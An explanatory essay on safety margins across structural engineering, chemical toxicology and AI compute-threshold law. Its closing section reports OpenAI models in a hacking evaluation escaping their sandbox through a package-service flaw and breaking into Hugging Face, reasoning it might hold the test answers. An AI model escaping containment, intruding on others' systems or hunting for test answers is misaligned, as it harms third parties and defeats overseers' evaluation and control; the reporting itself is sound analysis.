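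The court did not blame de Havilland, which had followed the good practice of the time. The regulator decided it would need at least two airframes of each new prototype, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests, so that static testing could no longer distort the fatigue results.

### Challenger, 1986

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but on some earlier flights gas had eroded the rings or blown past them.

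Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, describes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* how officials had come to accept erosion of the shuttle's O-rings. On one earlier flight, the erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

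Engineers had designed the rings not to erode at all, and officials calculated the margin only after the damage appeared. Feynman compared the erosion to a beam in a new bridge cracking a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed and it has no safety factor. He regarded the erosion as a clue that something was wrong and said that nobody could infer safety from it.

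The safety factor of three was also a poor guide to the next flight. Officials predicted erosion with a formula fitted to past data, but some of the data points were twice the fitted value. So if the formula predicted erosion of a third of the radius, two-thirds was a reasonable possibility, which reduces the factor from 3 to 1.5. This calculation leaves out uncertainty about the jet of gas, whose strength depended on holes that formed in the joint's putty. Gas blowing past the rings also showed that a ring could fail with little or no erosion, which a margin on erosion depth does not cover.

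The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers had not recommended redesigning the joint or grounding the Shuttle until the problem was solved. Feynman saw a similar decline in standards in the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule let an engine run for a given time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failure. When turbine blades in one pump cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, officials made that the limit for blades, which left no margin. They then argued that no engine had failed, because only a complete fracture counted as a failure.

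### The floor under the total risk

The bridge and the airliner had margins against overload, and a different failure mechanism destroyed them. Suppose that a margin *k* lowers the probability *p*(*k*) of failure from overload, while a second mechanism causes failure with probability *q*, whatever the value of *k*. The structure survives only if it escapes both. If the two are independent, the total probability of failure is

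*F*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*(*k*))(1 − *q*) = *q* + (1 − *q*) *p*(*k*)

The last term cannot be negative, so the total never falls below *q*. This holds even if the two causes are not independent, because failure from either cause is at least as likely as failure from one of them.

The table applies the formula with *q* set to 1 in 100, which is roughly what working engineers estimated for the loss of a Shuttle. It covers the two structures from the earlier discussion of reliability, one whose loads and strengths vary little and one whose loads and strengths vary a lot. The relative scatter in these loads and strengths stays the same as the factor increases.

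| Structure | Safety factor | Failure from overload, *p*(*k*) | Total, with *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little scatter | 2 | 4 in a million | 1.0004% |
| Little scatter | 3 | 1 in 8 billion | 1.0000% |
| Large scatter | 2 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Large scatter | 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |

For the first structure, raising the factor from 2 to 3 makes overload about 30,000 times less likely but hardly changes the total probability of failure. For the second structure, the same increase is well worth making, because overload is still the more likely way to fail at a factor of 2. A larger margin is useful as long as *p*(*k*) is large compared with *q*. Once it isn't, engineers can reduce the total only by working on the second mechanism, and they first have to suspect that it exists. A reliability index calculated from loads and strengths doesn't show when they have reached this point, because it describes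 only *p*(*k*).

*q* is fixed in the formula, but a margin can also raise it by discouraging people from looking for other dangers. In early 1954, the Comet's strong cabin and long test life gave investigators a reason to look for the cause outside the cabin.

### When spare strength absorbs a surprise

In other cases a margin has protected against something that nobody planned for. When the main span at Tacoma fell, the side spans sagged and the towers tilted 12 feet towards the shore. The anchorages that held the cables were undamaged, and the piers had only local damage. Ammann and colleagues judged that the anchorages could safely resist greater forces than the original bridge had imposed. The designers had not planned for a collapse, but it loaded the anchorages by pulling on the cables, and the anchorages had strength to spare against that kind of load.

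A surprise of this kind makes *q* depend on *k*. Suppose one in 100 structures with little scatter has the construction error discussed earlier, which halves its resistance. The error adds 5 in 1,000 to the total risk at a factor of 2, but only about 3 in 100,000 at a factor of 3. The floor drops as the margin grows because the error acts on the same quantity as the margin.

A strength margin helps more against fatigue than against flutter, but less than against a simple overload. A thicker skin adds static strength and also slows cracking, because it lowers the stress in the metal. A metallurgist told the Comet inquiry that designers can tolerate the small variations likely in manufacture if they keep the general stress low. De Havilland accordingly planned to use thicker material and redesign the windows.

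However, an engineer cannot tell from the static factor alone how much fatigue life it provides. *Models and methods for probabilistic safety assessment of steel structures* (Maljaars, Leander and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard rule for welded steel joints, in which the number of cycles to failure is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress range. Halving the stress range therefore multiplies the life by eight. To use such a rule, an engineer needs to know the stress where cracks start and the whole history of loading, not only the greatest load. De Havilland's calculated stress near the windows was in effect an average over two or three inches of skin, but the cracks started at points where the stress was much higher.

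The general safety record of buildings also supports margins that rest on experience. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, argues that older structural codes achieved high safety by writing down practices known to work, even though not all the uncertainties were understood. In the early 1970s, structural failures killed about 14 people a year in the United Kingdom, about half of them during construction. Per hour of exposure, accidents at home were about a thousand times as deadly as structural failures.

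This record suggests that *q* is low for ordinary buildings, at least where codes and inspections are good. Builders have put up a great many similar structures, and most of the ways they fail are already known. Engineers had no such experience with designs like the Tacoma bridge and the Comet. The bridge's width was 1/72 of its main span, an unprecedented ratio, and the Comet combined a new cruising altitude with an unusually high cabin pressure.

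Some engineers think margins get too much attention even for familiar structures. In 1993, as the new European codes increased the reliance on partial factors, Thorburn and MacArthur argued that overemphasizing these factors hides the real risk of failure. In their opinion, adjusting the factors affects cost and how well a structure works in normal use, but the greatest danger to the public is gross error in design or construction. Code writers refine *p*(*k*), while most of the risk lies in *q*. This is truer of a missing connection, which someone has to find by checking the drawings or the site, than of errors that only weaken a beam.

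### Margins designed for cracks

The aviation industry responded to the Comet accidents by adding a separate margin for fatigue. The British regulator had already proposed one in June 1953, seven months before the Elba accident. Under this proposal, manufacturers would apply a pressure of 1.33*P* to a cabin 15,000 times. The number of cycles was meant to cover all the flights in an aircraft's life, and the extra third of pressure to cover variation between cabins of the same design. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, later studied how cracks behaved in another Comet cabin under repeated pressure.

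A fatigue margin has to be large because fatigue lives vary widely. Maljaars and colleagues collected tests in which 1,477 specimens of one type of welded steel joint had failed. At a given stress, the standard deviation of the logarithm (base 10) of the life was 0.30, so the middle 95% of lives span a factor of about 15. A designer has to divide the typical life by 4 to stay two standard deviations below it. For static strength with a scatter of 10%, the designer needs a factor of only 1.25 to do the same.

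Designers who rely on such a factor retire a part before it is likely to crack, an approach called safe-life design. It works less well if the part leaves the factory with a flaw. In damage-tolerant design, engineers assume that a crack exists. They calculate how fast it will grow, make sure the structure can still carry its loads while cracked, and schedule inspections to find the crack in time. American rules have required this approach for most of the main structure of new airliners since 1978.

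The calculation uses a law of crack growth. For steel, a simple version is

d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)³, with Δ*K* = *Y*Δ*s*√(π*a*)

Here *a* is the depth of the crack, *N* is the number of load cycles, Δ*s* is the range of stress in each cycle, *Y* depends on the geometry, and *C* comes from experiments. With a stress range of 100 newtons per square millimetre, a *Y* of 1, and the average *C* from Maljaars and colleagues, a crack takes about 3.7 million cycles to grow from 0.15 mm to 2 mm, but only about 950,000 more to reach 20 mm.

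If inspectors can find a crack at 2 mm and the part becomes unsafe at 20 mm, those 950,000 cycles are the lead time. Inspecting every 475,000 cycles gives them two chances to find the crack. But *C* also varies, and in weld metal a crack two standard deviations faster than average grows about 2.8 times as fast. That cuts the lead time to about 350,000 cycles and the inspection interval to about 175,000. This margin is specific to the hazard, and each number in it comes from evidence about how cracks grow.

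Damage-tolerant design, which allows flight with a damaged part, is compatible with Feynman's argument. The Comet inquiry also accepted that most aircraft develop some cracks. Feynman discussed flying with cracks in the turbine blades. At the time, the FAA counted any crack in a blade as a failure, but it was considering rules that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow. It would give that credit only after careful analysis with known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials. Feynman wrote that the Shuttle's main engine met none of these conditions. The O-rings did not meet them either, because the erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood.

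## Default safety factors for chemicals, and how data replace them

Toxicologists usually know less about a new food additive than engineers know about how cracks grow in steel, so they start from a standard safety factor of 100 and change it when they have evidence about that substance.

To set a limit for a chemical, toxicologists give groups of animals different doses, often for most of the animals' lives. They look for the highest dose that causes no detectable harm, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Dividing it by 100 gives the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. If rats suffer harm at 500 mg per kilogram of body weight a day but not at 50, the acceptable daily intake is 0.5 mg per kilogram, or 35 mg a day for an adult who weighs 70 kg.

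### Where the hundred came from

Lehman and Fitzhugh, pharmacologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed the factor in 1954. *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors* (Dourson and Stara, 1983) lists their reasons. People may be more sensitive than test animals, they differ more from one another than the animals do, some of them are ill, and the many substances in food may reinforce each other's effects.

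The factor of 100 had a looser basis. In the FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980), Fitzhugh recalled comparing the doses that harmed people with the doses that were safe in animals. His colleague Vos remembered that 100 had seemed so extravagant that nobody could be wrong by more than that. Another colleague, Woodard, mentioned a comparison of about 300 chemicals in which animals and humans differed by a factor of about 10 on average. Woodard said the pharmacologists multiplied this by another "nice round number of 10". But Woodard also thought they had perhaps chosen the figure first and justified it afterwards, and Fitzhugh agreed this was probably part of it.

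An international expert committee on food additives adopted the factor of 100 in a 1958 report. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, describe how toxicologists had come by the early 1980s to read the 100 as 10 for the difference between animals and people, times 10 for differences among people. The stated purpose of the aircraft factor of 1.5 had shifted similarly.

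### Four parts that data can replace

In the 1990s toxicologists divided each factor of 10 again, into one part for toxicokinetics and one for toxicodynamics. Toxicokinetics is how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a substance, and toxicodynamics is what the substance does once it reaches the organ it harms.

| Difference | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
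| From test animals to the average person | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| From the average person to sensitive people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

WHO's *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors for Interspecies Differences and Human Variability* (2005) explains the uneven split in the first row. Relative to body weight, blood flows through a rat's liver and kidneys about four times as fast as through a person's, so rats generally clear chemicals from the body faster. Dividing the overall factor of 10 by 4 left 2.5 for toxicodynamics. For differences among people, the experts found too little data to justify an uneven split, so they used the square root of 10 for both parts.

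Renwick, the toxicologist who proposed dividing the factor of 100 into parts, acknowledged that his limited data could have supported a factor of 10 for between-species toxicokinetics alone. According to Martin and colleagues, he chose values that multiplied to the existing total of 100 so that regulators would not have to re-evaluate every chemical.

Dividing the factor into four parts lets a measurement replace one part while the other three keep their default values. WHO illustrates this with an invented but realistic compound that damages the testes of rats. Rats clear the compound from 37 ml of blood plasma per minute per kilogram of body weight, and men clear it from 9.9 ml. The same dose therefore exposes a man's body to 3.7 times as much of the compound as a rat's (37/9.9). This figure replaces the default of 4.0, and the total becomes 3.7 × 2.5 × 3.16 × 3.16, or about 92.

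A change that small hardly affects the limit, but the measured value is still preferable under the guidance. To use a measured value, the guidance requires the assessor to identify which form of the chemical does the harm and to have measurements taken at relevant doses, by the right route into the body and in enough subjects. For differences among people, somebody must also decide how much of the population to protect, such as 95% or 97.5%. WHO treats this as a policy decision.

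### A smaller factor and a larger one

Carbamates, a group of pesticides, are an example of how evidence can lower the total safety factor. Their critical effect depends on the peak concentration in the blood, whereas the default toxicokinetic parts reflect total exposure over time. The peak varies at most half as much as total exposure, both between species and between people. An international panel on pesticide residues therefore halved both toxicokinetic parts, from 4.0 to 2 and from 3.16 to about 1.6, which makes the total factor 2.5 × 2 × 3.16 × 1.6, or about 25. For a carbamate with a NOAEL of 1 mg per kilogram, the limit rises from 0.01 to 0.04 mg per kilogram.

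The reduction applies to only one effect, so assessors also have to check the others. Suppose the same pesticide also damages the liver, with a NOAEL of 2 mg per kilogram, and nobody has special data on that effect, so its factor is still 100. Its limit is 2/100, or 0.02 mg, which is now stricter than the 0.04 mg for the first effect. The effect with the lowest NOAEL always sets the limit when every effect has a factor of 100, but when the factors differ, assessors have to calculate a limit for each effect and use the lowest.

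Evidence raised the safety factor for perfluorononanoic acid (PFNA), an industrial chemical found in drinking water. The Government of Canada's *Drinking water screening value for perfluorononanoic acid (PFNA)* started from 0.012 mg per kilogram a day, a dose estimated from a curve fitted to animal data. Studies of how rats and people handle the chemical gave a toxicokinetic factor of 73 instead of the default 4. Dividing the dose by 73 gives an equivalent human dose of 0.000164 mg per kilogram a day, before any allowance for the other three parts of the safety factor. With those parts at their default values, the total factor is about 1,800. A total factor of 100 would have left only 100/73, or about 1.4, to cover differences in response between rats and people and all differences among people.

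### How well the default has held up

Comparisons across many chemicals suggest that the default is about right on average but that individual chemicals vary widely around it. In a set of poisonous metal compounds that Dourson and Stara describe, the toxic dose for rats ranged from 2.5 to 152 times the toxic dose for people, with a geometric mean of about 12.

Researchers test the whole factor by combining the distributions of differences between species and among people. Martin and colleagues did so with data on 63 cancer drugs and on variation among mostly healthy adults. They estimated that 15–20% of chemicals would need a factor above 100 if the NOAEL came from rats. Their figures imply that a factor of 15 to 22 would be enough for the typical chemical. In other analyses, the share needing a factor above 100 ranges from under 5% to nearly 40%, depending largely on the distributions chosen.

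These estimates are not counts of people harmed, because actual intake may be far below the limit. The cancer drug data are also a poor match for food, because doctors usually inject the drugs, the studies were short, and the patients were seriously ill. Still, the results help explain why experts disagree about whether the default is cautious. A factor of 100 can be several times too large for most chemicals and still be too small for one in six. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) state in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), that such factors tend to be conservative. Martin and colleagues deny that they represent a worst case.

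The size of a default therefore depends on what share of chemicals it should cover. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018) adds that covering the same share takes a larger factor when the distribution is uncertain. No law defines the share for the hundredfold factor, or the "appreciable risk" that an acceptable daily intake should avoid. Martin and colleagues use one proposed benchmark, fewer than 1 extra case of a mild effect in 100,000 people. They cite an estimate that the factor of 10 for human differences does not cover about 16 people in 100,000, even among mainly healthy adults.

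### Where dividing by 100 works badly

The protection gained by lowering a dose depends on the slope of the dose-response curve. Dourson and Stara examined 490 tests of lethal doses in rats. At the average slope, dividing the dose that kills half the animals by 2.4 reduces deaths to about 1 in 1,000. About 8% of the chemicals had such shallow slopes that even a tenfold cut would not achieve this. At the shallowest slope, roughly 8% of the animals would still die after a tenfold cut. Steep curves require a smaller divisor for the same protection, but they leave little room for error near the harmful range, because a 2.4-fold overdose can raise deaths from 1 in 1,000 to half.

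Dividing by a safety factor also assumes that a lower dose is never more harmful. If the response is non-monotonic, rising, falling and rising again as the dose increases, a hundredth of a dose that was harmless in an animal test may still be harmful.

Toxicologists generally assume that any exposure to a chemical that directly damages genetic material carries some probability of harm. If a dose causes tumours in 10% of animals and the risk falls in proportion to the dose, a hundredth of that dose still causes tumours in 1 in 1,000, and reducing the risk to 1 in 100,000 requires dividing the dose by 10,000. EFSA's *Statement on the derivation of Health‐Based Guidance Values (HBGVs) for regulated products* describes setting an ordinary intake limit as inappropriate for substances that raise this concern. WHO lists other options, such as estimating the risk at low doses or reducing exposure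 as far as practicable.

Mixtures were among the original reasons for the hundredfold factor, but an international meeting on pesticide residues decided in 1981 that they required no change in how experts set limits, because data were lacking and the possible combinations were endless. Chemicals that affect the same organ in similar ways can add up even when each is below its own limit. Health Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* (2018) therefore added the concentrations of two related chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as fractions of their limits. Water with each at 60% of its limit would fail, because the sum, 1.2, exceeds 1. The Government of Canada (2024) has since replaced its limits for individual chemicals in this family with one objective for the total.

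People can also differ by much more than a factor of 10. Some inherit a version of a liver enzyme that breaks down certain drugs very slowly. Martin and colleagues report that protecting 99% of one such group would require a toxicokinetic factor of 52 instead of 3.16. The group forms a separate peak in the distribution, so data on the general population can miss it.

Newborns are another sensitive group. In a study of 44 drugs, the time to eliminate half the dose was more than 3.2 times the adult average in 26% of full-term babies in their first week and 70% of premature ones. After two months, none exceeded that ratio. Children as a whole are not always more sensitive than adults. In one review of chemically induced cancer in rodents, younger animals were more susceptible in 37% of the studies and older ones in 53%. But tests on adult animals cannot predict harm to development, which depends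 on exposure at particular stages of growth.

### The children's factor and the burden of proof

In the United States, the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to apply an extra tenfold margin for infants and children when it sets limits for pesticide residues in food. Multiplied by the usual factor of 100, this gives a default of 1,000. The extra factor covers possible harm before and after birth, as well as gaps in the data on children's exposure and sensitivity. The EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children.

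This rule places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a smaller margin. A lack of evidence that children are more sensitive is not enough to remove the factor, because the factor applies when nobody has looked for such evidence. The international committee's 1958 wording also set a default, but it placed the burden on anyone who wanted a larger margin, since it considered a factor of 100 adequate "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary".

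EFSA's rule is more flexible. Bennekou and colleagues keep 100 as the default factor, but when relevant data on a substance exist, assessors must replace the part of it that those data cover. Assessors may also use another value if they explain why. Bennekou and colleagues also recommend an international expert review of the default, because regulators around the world use it and would have to agree to a change.

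A default can give companies a reason to do research. Dourson and Stara report that the FDA used a factor of 100 when it had long-term animal studies, 1,000 when it had only shorter studies in two species, and 2,000 when it had only shorter studies in one species. A company could get a higher permitted intake for its chemical by running the longer study. The incentive is weaker when a company expects new data to raise the factor, as data did for PFNA. Martin and colleagues argue that defaults should be reasonable worst cases, so that better data would usually lower them, and that current defaults are not cautious enough to have this effect. Data suitable for replacing defaults are also scarce. In 2005 WHO knew of only a few assessments that had used such data, and it noted that the amount of data often depends on a chemical's economic importance.

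Evidence can change a default for all chemicals, not just for one. Regulators often have to estimate a lifetime NOAEL from a study of about 90 days. Dourson and Stara supported a factor of 10 for this step, although the average ratio in their data was only about 2. After reviewing several larger comparisons, Bennekou and colleagues recommend a factor of 2, provided that the shorter study is reliable and examined similar effects.

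All these factors start from a measured relation between dose and harm, often based on only two or three data points. If a dose harms 5% of animals, a group of 20 will show no cases about 36% of the time. A small study can therefore miss an effect and produce a higher NOAEL and a more lenient limit. Toxicologists can reduce this problem by fitting a curve to all the results and starting from the lower confidence limit of the dose that causes a chosen level of harm. Weaker data then widen the confidence interval and lower the starting dose.

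Curve fitting does not help with an effect that the study never examined. For products that need approval, Bennekou and colleagues advise regulators to seek the missing data first and to consider an extra safety factor only if getting the data is not feasible.

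## Fixed training-compute thresholds

Several laws attach duties to every AI model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Legislators have no equivalent of the dose toxicologists start from, which did no detectable harm in a test.

Developers can estimate that amount in advance. Training a typical language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

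training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the European threshold and less than half the American one.

### What the laws count and require

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This total includes all the steps meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

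A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. As with the extra safety factor for children in American pesticide law, whoever wants lighter treatment has the burden of proof.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

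According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators responded to objections by raising the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding all models below the compute threshold. They also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 and $500 million figures but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-model law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

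The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. That lower threshold came closer to a hazard-specific margin than anything in the current laws, because its drafters had the design of pathogens in mind.

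### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and therefore its potential for harm. Developers can measure it cheaply, and outsiders can in principle check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Developers also know it before training ends, whereas a capability evaluation needs a model to test and skilled testers, so a regulator who waits for test results may learn of a dangerous model only after it exists.

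Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold exempts small developers. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 costs about $14 million. Few universities or young companies can spend $140 million on one model, though a well-funded startup can spend $14 million.

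Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned and experts completed in 2025, took a similar position. It described compute as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", as quoted in the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. According to Mondaq's *california releases comprehensive report for ai governance*, the report also discussed thresholds based on company size, model performance and number of users, and described compute as a poor proxy for risk.

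When the threshold is used as a first filter, missing a dangerous model is a worse error than selecting a harmless one. A later test can clear a harmless model, though testing takes resources, but the law requires no later test for models the filter misses. The threshold should therefore be low enough to catch nearly every model that might be dangerous, even if most of the models it catches are harmless. The American threshold was not low when California adopted it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it.

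A high threshold makes more sense as a way to limit the number of regulated companies. That is a legitimate aim, especially for a new law, but such a threshold, like the city's rule of inspecting lifts only in tall buildings, does not provide a safety margin.

### Better algorithms

A fixed line also changes its meaning as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years developers need only 1/*g*^*t* of the original amount. The threshold has lost a factor of ten when *g*^*t* = 10, which gives

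*t* = ln 10 / ln *g*

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated *g* in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a curve relating performance to compute, data and date, using results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which corresponds to a *g* of 2.8. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that *g* had risen to about 4.

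The table applies these values to the 10^26 threshold that the executive order set in October 2023. The last column gives the compute that would be needed to reach the same capability in December 2026.

| Estimate | *g* | Years to lose a factor of ten | Equivalent of 10^26 after 3.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4 × 10^24 |
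| Amodei's guess | 4 | 1.7 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 | 1.4 | 6 × 10^23 |

On the central estimate, the 2023 threshold would now have to be 25 times lower to still cover models of the same capability. Even at the slow end of the estimated range, it would have to be six times lower.

These values of *g* are averages, and the actual gain varies by model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the historical gain came from innovations that save more compute in larger models. Efficiency improved much more slowly for small models than the averages suggest. A small developer's progress towards a dangerous capability may therefore be slower than the table implies.

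Another gap in the estimates has the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is the aim of pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Better reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without changing any estimate of *g* based on text prediction.

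Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would not go out of date when pretraining became more efficient, because loss is a result of training. But it would not cover what the model learns after pretraining, and Kaplan says a full system of limits would have to make up for this.

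### Inference, distillation and narrow models

A model's abilities also depend on inference compute, the operations it uses to produce answers, which a training-compute threshold doesn't count. If a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 20 of them give an 88% chance of at least one success. A user who can recognise the successful attempt can therefore get a working attack fairly reliably, with no further training. This method suits hacking because the user can see whether an attack works, whereas a user with 20 designs for a chemical weapon might not know which to choose. Many recent models also improve when they produce longer chains of reasoning before they answer.

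In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 such examples to train several smaller models. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. Its base model had trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the formula took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Even if each example contained 10,000 tokens and the model trained on all of them twice, distillation would have added less than 0.1% to that total. The distilled model remained well below every threshold in current law, although much of its ability came from a larger model whose training DeepSeek did not have to repeat.

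Legislators can write rules for this case. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million to train. But to enforce such a rule, a regulator must know where a model's training data came from, which is harder to verify than the number of chips.

Training compute is also a poor guide to the risk of narrow models. A model that works only with proteins can be relevant to biological weapons with far less compute than a chatbot, because it does not have to learn unrelated subjects such as law, history and French. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, was trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold in the revoked executive order but only 1% of its general threshold. The EU's presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so a specialised biological model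 could exceed 10^25 operations without triggering it.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded from changes like these that the existing thresholds were likely to fail. In one of her examples, much smaller models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, had overtaken Falcon 180B within about a year. By the formula, that Llama model used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. She argued that legislators were relying on predictions of which capabilities appear at which scale, and that researchers could not make such predictions. She recommended thresholds that move with the range of models in use, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

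Heim and Koessler could accept most of this evidence, because a filter needs only a rough correlation between compute and capability. Among models built in the same year with similar methods, more compute usually brings more capability. The disagreement is about how long a particular threshold remains useful and whether legislators will change it in time.

### Errors in both directions

The EU's threshold already covers more models than its drafters had in mind. When the EU agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the Commission said that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at that scale. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, intended the chapter for 5 to 15 providers and warned that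 the threshold could come to cover hundreds of models. The model and provider counts are not directly comparable, since one provider can have many models, but each covered model creates work for the provider and the regulator.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP. They also forecast that a threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

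A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload stable, but it also rises as the largest runs grow. A capability that is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to design a new pathogen, does not become safer when other models overtake the one that has it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers would have to rise at that rate, while one meant to keep covering the same capability would have to fall by a factor of *g* each year. With a *g* of 2.8, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of 11 to 14 every year, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

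Fixed thresholds can also miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment noted that SB 53 would not capture DeepSeek's latest models in 2025, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) than comparable American models. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it leaves that risk to future legislation.

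The threshold also missed some frontier models. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and some considerably less. The models below the threshold included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI's growing role in research to speed up progress further.

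backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. It is therefore close to what SB 53 counts. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded 10^26.

If even one Claude model exceeded SB 53's training-compute threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer under the law and has to publish a safety framework. But the duties to publish a report on release and to notify the state of incidents apply only to frontier models, so the law would not require either for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable it was.

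McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. This weakens one argument for compute thresholds. Developers can easily measure their compute, but they usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, and outside analysts' estimates are evidently unreliable. A regulator needs access to the developer's records to check compliance. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

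### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off. The models worked in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

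According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the incident involved about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own), about 700 of which joined the attack. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released during the incident, also took part.

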